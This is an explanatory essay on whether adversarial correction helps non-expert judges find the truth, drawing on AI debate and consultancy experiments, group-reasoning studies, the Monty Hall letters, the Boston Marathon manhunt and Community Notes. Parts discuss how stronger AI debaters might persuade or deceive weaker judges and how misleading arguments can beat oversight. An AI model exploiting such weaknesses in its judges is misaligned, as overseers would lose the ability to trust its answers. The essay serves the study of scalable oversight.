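# Does Adversarial Public Correction Help Non-Expert Judges Find the Truth? Evidence from Crowds and Lessons for AI Debate

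## What it means for correction to help a judge who cannot check the answer

People who cannot check a claim themselves often depend on someone else to challenge it in front of them. Forum readers do this when they read the replies before believing a post. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a formal version in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. In both settings, open opposition may expose errors the audience would have missed, but it can also lead the audience to reject a true claim.

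Viewers of a public debate about the origin of COVID-19, which ended in early 2024, had to judge claims they could not check. One side held that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and pointed to a man who fell ill on 8 December 2019 and had no connection with the city's wildlife market. The other side answered that the man had gone into hospital that day with dental trouble, caught the virus there on 16 December, and been recorded under the wrong date. The first side replied that this correction rested on one anonymous interview, and that even on the later date somebody outside the market must have infected him. The exchange comes from *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten in which Scott Alexander summarised some fifteen hours of argument. Each argument seems decisive until the other side answers it. A viewer with no training in epidemiology and no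 access to the hospital's files has little to go on except how each side responds to the other.

Such a viewer is a judge, meaning the person or AI model that must decide which answer is right. A weak judge knows less or is less capable than those arguing.

### Public correction, debate, critique and consultancy

Public correction means disputing a claim where third parties can see both the claim and the objection, such as in a reply under a social-media post rather than a private message to its writer. Nobody appoints the corrector, and nothing ensures that a competent one turns up. Correctors can also make false corrections, which are mistaken objections to accurate claims. To a reader who cannot check the claim, a false correction looks just like a valid one.

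Debate adds rules to adversarial correction. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to find the other's mistakes.

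"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge leans to Bali, which sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Alaska then looks right, until the second agent mentions an expedited passport service that takes two weeks. Because the judge may have felt sure at each point, the debate continues even when the judge feels able to decide, and ends only when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. A comment thread has no such rule. It ends when people lose interest, and a reader may see the passport objection before anyone has answered it.

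Bowman's 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe a version of debate for experiments. The judge faces a question with two possible answers, the debaters have more information or skill than the judge, and the judge should be able to check the evidence they present. The judge may also decline to give a confident verdict if neither side makes a good case. Many experiments create the debaters' advantage through information asymmetry, where the debaters can read evidence, such as a long story, that the judge sees only in the excerpts they quote.

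A critic examines one proposed answer and tells the judge what, if anything, is wrong with it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model says whether it agrees, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Because the second model is free to agree, its objection gives the judge some information. Many debate experiments instead assign the two debaters opposite answers, so one of them always has to argue for something false and the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that they disagree.

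In consultancy, one expert adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Researchers compare it with debate to see what the opponent adds. Consultancy comes in two forms, and the difference between them matters a good deal. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter tells the adviser which answer to defend, and usually assigns the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser defends the answer it prefers.

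### The claim that lies are harder to defend

Public correction, debate and critique all depend on the idea that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as Irving and colleagues put it for their debate game. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can see, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge will recognise. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who wins, and the winner is probably the better player.

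The claim depends on two conditions that hold in Go, where the rules settle the score and both players are strong. Neither is guaranteed in an argument about the real world. Irving and colleagues proved results for idealised judges, but called the claim an empirical matter for any particular setting. They also gave a case where debate cannot work at all. If two agents argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails, and nobody ever shows the coin, the judge learns nothing however long they argue.

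In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues questioned whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Bowman added a third doubt, that the simplest argument for a true answer may be too complex for any judge to follow. In that case, a lie might be refutable in principle, but the refutation would not convince the judge.

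The claim also leaves out motive, because it compares the difficulty of lying with the difficulty of refuting a lie when both parties are trying. Peter Miller, who argued the animal-origin side in the COVID-19 debate, complained to Alexander that people get rich by spreading falsehoods and almost nobody can make money by debunking them. In AI debate, the training reward is supposed to supply the motive, but people who correct falsehoods in public need a different one.

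### Compared with what

Suppose judges pick the right answer 75% of the time after hearing a debate. Whether the debate helped depends on how often they would have been right without it, and researchers use at least four different baselines for this comparison.

One baseline is the judge's prior belief, which is what that same judge thought before hearing any argument. Another is the direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy after seeing the question and the candidate answers but no argument. On a question with two options, random guessing gets 50%, but judges often do better from general knowledge or because one option sounds odd. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noted that a judge may not need the article at all for one of their reading tasks. If judges score 75% on such a task unaided, a debate that leaves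 them at 75% has not improved their accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues use "direct QA" for a judge choosing between two given answers, while Elasky and colleagues use it for a model solving the problem from scratch, which measures how hard the task is. Elasky and colleagues' nearest equivalent to the direct-answer baseline is "openings-only consultancy", where the judge sees the proposed solution and no further argument for it.

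The third comparison is consultancy, which isolates what the opponent contributes. The fourth is an expert ceiling, the accuracy of someone who has the information or expertise the judge lacks. In a reading task, this can be the same judge with the full article. Harder questions require a specialist. Bowman's slides describe a set of graduate-level science questions that people in the same subfield can answer but people from other sciences struggle with, even with Google and tens of minutes. The ceiling helps us judge how large a gain is. If debate lifts judges from 55% to 70%, it closes three quarters of the gap to an expert who scores 75%, but less than 40% of the gap to one who scores 95%. Debate is ultimately meant for questions that no expert can answer, and we can't measure an expert ceiling for those.

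Kenton and colleagues ran all of these comparisons, with AI models as both debaters and judges, and their results depend on the baseline. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Compared with the direct-answer baseline, debate improved accuracy on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, though not to the level of a judge who had read the article. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

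A hypothetical example shows how weak a baseline assigned consultancy can be. Suppose a judge follows the consultant 80% of the time, whether the consultant is right or wrong. In assigned consultancy, the consultant is right half the time, so the judge scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. If the consultant instead chooses its own side and is right on 90% of questions, the same judge, though no more discerning, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A debate in which this judge scores 65% would beat assigned consultancy by 15 points but fall 9 points short of consultancy where the consultant chooses its side.

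Open consultancy also has a weakness, because the judge's 74% accuracy depends on the consultant being right. When the consultant is wrong, the judge is wrong four times in five. That may be acceptable for someone who wants good answers now from a mostly reliable adviser, but it works badly for someone who wants to find out when the adviser is mistaken, which is the usual reason for having a judge.

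### What a net gain hides

An average can also hide harm. Suppose 50 of 100 judges start with the right answer to a claim. After reading a correction, 20 judges move from wrong to right and 10 move from right to wrong, so 60 end up right. A study that compared one group who saw the correction with another who did not would report a gain of 10 percentage points. It would report the same gain if 10 judges had moved from wrong to right and none had been misled, so the result would not show that the correction misled a fifth of the judges who had been right.

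A researcher has to ask the same judges before and after the correction to see which ones change their answers. Some people answer differently the second time for no apparent reason, so the study also needs a control group that answers twice without reading anything in between. Counting changed answers still misses judges who keep a wrong answer and become more confident in it, which is a reason to ask for probabilities as well as choices.

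The hidden harm matters most when the audience changes. In the example, the correction persuades 40% of the judges who start wrong to switch to the right answer, and misleads 20% of those who start right. If the same rates apply to a better-informed group, in which 80 of 100 judges start right, the correction helps 8 and misleads 16, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The two effects cancel when two thirds of the judges start right. A procedure tested on novices can therefore lower accuracy among people who know more, even if both rates stay the same.

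Correctors need the same scrutiny as judges. Suppose that 10% of the claims on a platform are false, and a corrector flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 80 of the 100 false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones. So 45 of its 125 corrections, or 36%, are wrong, because true claims are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces many false corrections.

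If *b* is the share of claims that are false, *h* the share of false claims that the corrector flags and *e* the share of true claims that it flags by mistake, then the share of its corrections that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*e*). The corrector in the example, which flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones, would be right 94% of the time if half of all claims were false, but only about 25% of the time if 2% were. When 10% of claims are false, halving its mistakes on true claims to 2.5% would improve its corrections more than catching every false claim would. Its corrections would be right 78% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second.

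Accepting corrections can still help a reader even if a third of them are wrong. Suppose a reader would otherwise believe all 1,000 claims and be right about 900 of them. Accepting every correction raises that number to 935, because the corrections fix 80 false beliefs and overturn 45 true ones. On a platform where only 2% of claims are false, accepting every correction lowers the number from 980 to 947. For a reader who starts out believing everything, accepting every correction helps only if more than half of the corrections are right, and few readers know whether they are.

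### Which errors the judge makes

A judge who rules on one proposed answer at a time can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). Work on fact-checking often reverses these labels, treating a flag as the positive. The table gives invented results for a judge who rules on 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
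| Judge accepts | 64 | 5 (false positives) |
| Judge rejects | 16 (false negatives) | 15 |

This judge's accuracy is 79%. A second judge who accepts every answer without reading it would score 80%, because 80% of the answers are right. Plain accuracy therefore ranks the careless judge higher.

Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the judge separately on the right answers and the wrong answers, then taking the plain average of the two scores. For the wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified (15 of 31, or 48%), and recall is the share of wrong answers the judge caught (15 of 20, or 75%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. It is 0.59 for the wrong answers and 0.86 for the right ones, so macro-F1 is 0.72. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.89 on the right answers and zero on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1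 of 0.44.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy would reward a judge who settles on one verdict. But macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, even when one kind of mistake does more harm. When a verdict serves as a training reward, a false positive teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds credit the model had earned. The two error rates are therefore worth examining separately, as Elasky and colleagues did. In the pairings of models where debate helped, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and false negatives stayed roughly flat. Another procedure could raise macro-F1 by the same amount by making judges more likely to accept good answers, but it would be much less useful for catching bad ones.

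### The Rootclaim debate and the missing answer key

Every calculation so far requires knowing which answers are right. Irving and colleagues knew this in their first experiment, where the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Because each digit was labeled, they could report that debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The COVID-19 debate had no labels against which to measure a judge's accuracy.

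The debate began when Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, offered to bet $100,000 on the conclusions of Rootclaim, a project he runs that tries to settle disputed questions by assigning explicit probabilities to each piece of evidence. One of those conclusions was that the virus came from a laboratory, and Miller took the other side. The two agreed on two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The judges were better prepared than most lay readers, and each spent about 100 hours on the debate. After three long sessions, both decided for Miller and an animal origin in separate verdicts.

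Alexander reports moving from close to 50–50 before the debate to 90–10 for an animal origin after it. A prediction market on who would win opened at 70–30 for the laboratory side and swung towards Miller as the videos came out, though Alexander suspects that some late traders relied on hints from the participants' behaviour. Wilf was not persuaded, and by the end Rootclaim had raised its probability of a leak. Six people, including both debaters and both judges, estimated the odds from the same evidence, and their estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude, according to Astral Codex Ten. Part of that spread comes from Miller's most extreme odds, which were not meant seriously, as Alexander acknowledged in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

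All of these figures measure persuasion. Measuring accuracy would require knowing where the virus came from, and some of the evidence has still not been shared. WHO (2025) reported that its 27-member advisory group found that the weight of the available evidence suggests an animal source. It added that China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. In *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, 23 of the group's original members again wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) instead presents a laboratory leak as the virus's "true origins". Some US intelligence agencies also favour a laboratory accident, with low to moderate confidence, while virologists who study pandemic origins are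 much less divided, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

The verdict agrees with most specialists, which is some evidence that it is correct. But the judges reached it largely by weighing what those specialists had published, so the agreement is not an independent check on the procedure. Wilf (2024), giving the losing side's explanation in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, argued that Rootclaim had deliberately avoided extreme odds while Miller had not, and that judges who could not settle a point roughly averaged the two sides' odds, which favoured the side with the more extreme number. The judges' written decisions count against this, since both judges treated their calculations as secondary to ordinary reasoning. Still, the two-to-nil vote alone does not show whether the evidence or the presentation persuaded them.

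To measure accuracy, researchers therefore test judges on questions whose answers someone already knows. They then have to argue that judges would do as well when the answer is unknown.

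## When open argument finds the right answer and when it spreads confident error

Psychologists have tested open argument for decades on questions with known answers, and the results depend heavily on the question. Small groups who discuss one logic puzzle solve it several times as often as people working alone. But pairs who discuss a misleading geography question become less accurate and more confident. Anyone planning to open a question to argument should therefore first work out which case it resembles.

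### Answers that people can show each other

Much of the evidence in favour of argument comes from the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it.

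*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that in Moshman and Geil (1998), 70% to 80% of participants solved the puzzle after discussing it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone. Later studies found smaller but still large gains. Mercier and colleagues (2016) reported success rates of 20% alone and 63% in groups, and Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported 9% alone and 50% in groups.

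People can learn the right answer in a group even when its members are competing. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced friendly discussion with competitive auctions, and participants learned the puzzle just as well. They credited the pooling of information and participants' ability to see their payoffs. A judge in a real dispute gets the pooled information but usually doesn't get a payoff that shows who was right.

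The selection task is a demonstrable question, meaning that non-experts can recognise the right answer once someone explains it. According to Laughlin and Ellis (1986), this requires people to share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or ordinary logic, and to have enough information to settle it. Whoever has the answer must also have the ability, motivation and time to show why it is right, and everyone else must know enough to follow the explanation.

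Groups could also do well simply because members follow whoever sounds most certain and that person tends to be right. To separate the two explanations, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. One was about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball cost 10 cents, as many people say, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Each student then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how sure its writer had been. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Students with the right answer did not switch in any of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

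A larger online experiment used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer properly. The more confident half switched about as often as the less confident half (42% against 36%). Trouche and colleagues also altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had answered the altered version correctly was persuaded by it.

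When students discussed the original puzzle face to face, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 analysed groups in which at least one member had started with the right answer adopted it, though in four of them the most confident person was someone else. A question is demonstrable only if people agree on what its words mean. Trouche and colleagues excluded a twelfth group, which had rejected a correct member's answer because a widow, the group argued, might count as neither married nor unmarried.

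Groups can settle on a wrong answer even when the right one can be demonstrated. Trouche and colleagues gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, the right answer won in 14 of the 15 groups where somebody had it. On the third, about the profit from buying and selling a stamp, it won in only 8 of 13, and the children's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as their correctness did. The children who had solved it gave sound reasons, but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. In an earlier experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), pairs of adults worked on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted that partner's answer.

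### Questions that mislead most people

Few disputed questions have an answer that can be demonstrated, as a card puzzle does. When nobody can show why an answer is right, people rely on weaker signals, the most obvious being confidence. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested how well confidence identifies the right answer. Participants answered two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people's answers would not always be chosen. He then matched participants into pairs who never met and took the more confident member's answer to each question.

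This rule beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people get right, but did worse than either member on questions that most people get wrong. The table shows results for judging which of two crooked lines is longer, and for general-knowledge questions, which appear in Koriat's supplement.

| Percentage correct | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
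|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

The drop from 23.1% to 19.2% on misleading general-knowledge questions could be due to chance, but the drop on the perceptual tasks was too large to be due to chance.

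Koriat attributes the pattern to how people become confident. Someone choosing between two answers recalls a few clues and feels sure when nearly all of them favour the same answer. People with similar experience recall similar clues. If the clues are good, the popular answer is right and its supporters are the most confident. But when asked for the capital of Australia, many people recall clues that favour Sydney over Canberra, so those who wrongly choose Sydney tend to be both more numerous and more confident. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, and indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is right.

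These pairs never spoke. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether conversation would expose the error by having 40 real pairs judge the lines separately and then agree on an answer. Discussion improved accuracy on the ordinary questions but reduced it on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 57.7% alone to 57.2% together. On misleading questions where the pair ended up wrong, the partners' average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. Another 40 pairs showed the same pattern on true-or-false questions about geography.

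The loss is more striking when compared with the puzzle groups. On the misleading line questions, individuals were right 33% of the time. If partners had answered independently, about 56% of pairs would have included someone with the right answer. Pairs would have matched that figure if that person had always prevailed, as in Trouche and colleagues' adult groups, but they scored below 33%. Confidence explains only part of this, since the more confident partner prevailed in 58% of disagreements about lines and 65% of those about geography. Discussion also shifted accuracy further than following the more confident partner would have. Koriat suggests that the arguments may have favoured the popular answer. One participant argued that a line had more segments, which is a reasonable clue to length but is sometimes misleading.

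One defence is to identify misleading questions in advance and distrust the popular answer to them, but people find such questions hard to spot. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist then at the University of Basel, suggested this defence in The Psychologist when Koriat's 2012 results came out. Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, told participants that half of a set of perceptual questions had fooled most people, and asked them to find those questions. They flagged 51% of the misleading questions and 49% of the ordinary ones, and did no better on geography questions. People could tell which questions were misleading only when Koriat told them the right answers. They then flagged 64% of the most misleading questions and 35% of the easiest.

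Trick problems were an exception. People flagged 45% of problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, compared with 20% of ordinary calculations. Some people could apparently sense that a quick answer needed checking, whereas a misleading geography question feels the same as a straightforward one.

So an organiser can't sort questions by whether they feel tricky. It is more useful to ask what someone with the right answer could show a doubter. For the crooked lines, a measuring tool would have settled the matter, but Koriat's participants had none and could only point at features of the lines.

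### Confidence and early agreement

In a larger audience, confidence can spread from person to person. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 52 people for numerical facts, such as the length of a river, and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Only the top rating was a good sign of accuracy. Answers rated 6 were good or very good 80% of the time, but 39% of answers rated 5 were bad or very bad.

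Another 59 people then answered some of the same questions, saw one earlier participant's answer and confidence, and could revise their own. They kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% and adopted the other answer 4%. When the two answers were close, people tended to become more confident, even though two similar answers can share the same mistake. After seeing one other person's answer, high confidence was a less reliable sign of accuracy than before.

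To see where repeated exposure might lead, Moussaïd and colleagues simulated 52 people who followed these rules, met in random pairs and updated their answers over 300 rounds. Most of the simulated people converged on a shared answer, but it did not tend to be the true one. They sometimes gathered around one very confident person and sometimes around a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree at the start. A confident minority won over an unsure majority once it made up roughly 15% of the group.

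The 15% figure may not hold for real crowds because it assumes that people would follow the same rules for hundreds of exchanges, which nobody has tested. The simulated people also share only an answer and a confidence level, like people in a comment thread who post verdicts without giving reasons.

Groups that interact in person take more than confidence into account. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, seated two, three or four people around a touchscreen, with barriers that hid everything but their arms. After a brief glimpse of four blurred patterns, each person privately recorded which was the odd one out. The group then had to agree by sliding their fingers to the same corner, without speaking. Being right and being confident each made a person's answer more likely to be chosen. Confidence had less influence in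 larger groups, especially for people who were wrong. The groups did better than their average member but on average worse than their best member, and only 11 of 44 groups beat their best member.

People can be confidently wrong even when they bet money on their answers. Koriat describes an earlier experiment in which participants bet on their own answers and lost money on misleading questions because they bet heavily on the wrong ones. A bet shows that someone is sincere, so it helps guard against bluffing, but it doesn't correct a mistake that people honestly share.

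### Monty Hall and the letters to Marilyn vos Savant

Some questions mislead nearly everyone, even though anyone can check the answer. One is the Monty Hall problem, named after a game show host. In September 1990, a reader of the American magazine *Parade* sent it to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant. A game show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the doors the contestant didn't pick to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant replied that the contestant should switch, because switching wins two times in three.

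Suppose the contestant picks door 1. The car is behind each door with probability 1/3.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Result of staying | Result of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or 3 | Win | Lose |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Lose | Win |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Lose | Win |

Staying wins in one case of three and switching wins in two. The host's choice of which door to open makes the two remaining doors unequal, though intuition suggests that each has a probability of 1/2. If the player picked door 1 and the car is behind door 2, the host must open door 3, so the probability of seeing it open is 1. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, so the probability is 1/2, assuming that he picks between them at random. By Bayes' rule, once he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2), or 2/3.

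About 10,000 people wrote to vos Savant, nearly 1,000 of them with doctorates. By her count, roughly nine in ten letters from the general public and about two thirds of those from universities said she was wrong. Several mathematicians scolded her for spreading ignorance. A reader who judged the dispute by numbers, credentials or confidence would have concluded that she was mistaken.

Further explanation persuaded some of the critics, but playing the game was more convincing. Vos Savant asked schoolteachers to have their classes play it many times with cups and a hidden object, and the classes wrote back that switching won about twice as often as staying. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the century, refused to accept the answer until a friend ran a computer simulation in front of him. Even then he complained that he didn't see why it was true. One mathematics professor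 who had told vos Savant that she blew it wrote again to apologise.

Part of the dispute was about the question itself. The answer of 2/3 requires a host who always opens a losing door and always offers the switch. If the host had picked one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, he would have been equally likely to open that door whether the car was behind the contestant's door or the remaining one, and the critics' answer of 1/2 would have been correct. If he offered a switch only to contestants who had picked the car, switching would always lose. Hall told the *New York Times* in 1991 that he had been free to decide what to offer. Most of the critics had not noticed this ambiguity, but organisers of a dispute should settle such assumptions before the argument starts, or each side may defend the right answer to a different question.

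### A flawed proof and a manhunt

Two well-known cases of public checking online had opposite results. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a manuscript of about 100 pages that claimed to solve P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Specialists refuted the proof within about a week, working on a shared wiki and a blog run by the computer scientist Richard Lipton.

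They did so with objections that others could check. Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that the proof used, identified specific steps that failed. Other commenters noticed that the argument relied on how solutions to certain hard problems cluster. Solutions to another type of problem cluster in much the same way, but computers can solve that type quickly with school algebra. If the argument worked, it seemed it would also prove that these easy problems were hard. A reader with moderate training could follow this objection without working through the proof's 100 pages.

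All of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions held for the people doing the checking. They shared a mathematical language and had the whole manuscript, and the critics were able and eager to explain. Most people watching knew far less, but they could see that the objections were specific, that leading experts agreed on them and that the author had not answered them. Although those signs are decent evidence, relying on them means trusting a community of experts rather than following a demonstration.

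In April 2013, after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, thousands of Reddit users searched photographs of the crowd for suspects. They picked out several people for carrying large bags or standing in the wrong place. On the evening of 18 April, the FBI released pictures of two men, and some users decided that one of the men resembled a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. During the night, a post on Twitter reported that the Boston police had named the student over their radio. Thousands of people repeated it, including journalists. Alexis Madrigal of *The Atlantic* later went through the recordings and found no such announcement. By morning the police had identified two brothers who had no connection with the student. Reddit's general manager apologised to the student's family. On 23 April, people from Brown's rowing team spotted the student's body in the water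 off a park in Providence.

The crowd in Boston was far larger than the group that examined Deolalikar's proof, and probably tried just as hard. But it lacked the evidence that would have identified the bombers, which investigators held. People can also agree that two photographs look alike without being able to show that they are of the same person. Doubters could not point to a particular step that failed, and each person who repeated the identification made it look better supported.

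### Bystanders reading a correction

Most readers of an online dispute never join in. Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode, who study communication, have run many experiments on these bystanders. Typically, participants scroll through a simulated social-media feed that contains a false claim about health. Some also see another user correct it, and everyone then answers questions about the topic.

Corrections generally make bystanders less likely to believe a false claim, and a credible source helps. In a 2017 experiment on a false claim about the Zika virus, one reply from an ordinary user did not measurably reduce false beliefs, but one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. In a 2018 experiment, user corrections that linked to accurate news stories worked as well as related stories chosen by an algorithm. Tone seems to matter less. Bode, Vraga and Melissa Tully (2020) found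 that rude, neutral and sympathetic corrections reduced false beliefs by similar amounts. These experiments measured belief soon after people read the correction, in a feed they knew was part of a study, so the effects may be weaker in daily life.

Such experiments mostly place a true correction under a false post, so they measure the benefit of true corrections but not the harm of false ones. A false correction can also include a link or have a calm tone. The group experiments give some idea of when false corrections would do harm. On the demonstrable puzzles, an argument for a wrong answer persuaded almost nobody who had understood the right one. On Koriat's misleading questions, where nobody could demonstrate an answer, partners who began with the right answer often gave it up. False corrections are therefore likely to do the most harm where readers can't follow the reasoning and have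 to judge a reply by surface features such as links and tone.

Even accurate corrections can do harm if they make readers more suspicious in general. In survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. These interventions are broader than one user replying to another, so the same may not hold for a single reply. If it does, even a small loss of belief in true claims could outweigh the gain on a platform where most claims are true.

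Needless doubt appears to be common. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users of X asked the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If those ratings were roughly right, people who asked for a check were about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something inaccurate. Grok gave a mixed verdict on another fifth of the posts it answered about.

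Grok's verdicts can't be assumed correct. A second AI system agreed with 84% of a sample of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. In an earlier comparison that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. These figures suggest that many posts have no clear verdict, but they give no reason to think that Grok favours "true" over "false". Citing sources helped in Vraga and Bode's experiments, but only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

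A reader who doubts a true post needs someone to confirm it, and few correctors do. In figures that Wack and Warren cite, the fact-checking site PolitiFact rates claims "true" or "mostly true" in 11% of its articles, and Snopes does so in 29%. On X, users write and rate corrections through Community Notes, but its rules prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing beneath it. Confirmation seems to work, since Wack and others found in 2026 that fact-checks of accurate content can strengthen belief in it. A process that only lets critics object will tend to push its audience towards doubt, even when the original claim was right.

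### Convergence or cascade

In a cascade, people adopt an answer because others have, so support grows without new evidence. An onlooker can easily mistake a cascade for a dispute that is reaching the truth, because opinions converge in both. An onlooker can't tell them apart by rising confidence either, since Koriat's pairs became more confident whether they were right or wrong.

Tracing where each supporter got an answer helps show how much evidence is behind it. The thousands of posts naming the student in the Boston case led back to a supposed radio announcement and a perceived resemblance, so a reader who counted sources instead of posts would have found very little evidence. Critics of Deolalikar's proof had found faults in different parts of it, and other specialists could check each fault on its own.

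People who have changed their minds should also be able to explain or apply the reason. In Trouche and colleagues' online experiment, nearly everyone who switched could explain the right answer. In the student groups, 31 of the 55 people who ended up with the right answer could solve two new versions of the puzzle, one of which had a different answer. An organiser can run a similar test by changing a fact the argument depends on and asking the audience again. If people still accept the conclusion, they probably weren't following the argument.

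If the organiser records private answers before anyone speaks, the direction in which people later switch is informative. When a small minority wins over confident opponents, as lone members did in several puzzle groups, conformity is probably not the reason. Growth in an early majority is harder to interpret, because it happens both on ordinary questions, where the majority is right, and on misleading ones.

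Vos Savant's critics would have passed most of these tests. Many had reached their answer independently, could explain it, and could have applied it to a version with four doors, but they had not played the game. The most reliable sign that a dispute is heading towards the truth is that both sides have accepted a check whose result neither controls, such as playing a hundred rounds with cups or seeing whether a supposed proof of hardness would also apply to an easy problem. They should agree on the check, and on what each result would mean, before they see the result. Otherwise the loser can still say, as some of vos Savant's correspondents did, that the host was playing by different rules.

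## How Community Notes chooses which corrections to display

Community Notes, the correction system on X (formerly Twitter), ranks corrections by whether people who usually disagree both rate them helpful, a method called bridging. Volunteers write short corrections, known as notes, for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate those notes. X shows a note under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. This method doesn't require a test that both sides have accepted in advance, which most disputes on social media never get.

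The raters are judges, and many of them can't check a note's claims from their own knowledge. They also decide which corrections everyone else will see, unlike bystanders reading a comment thread.

### From a proposed note to a displayed one

X accepts contributors who have used the site for at least six months, confirmed a phone number and followed its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors begin by rating other people's notes and can write their own once X considers them reliable. Wack and Warren report that contributors had written 3.13 million notes and submitted 235 million ratings by October 2026.

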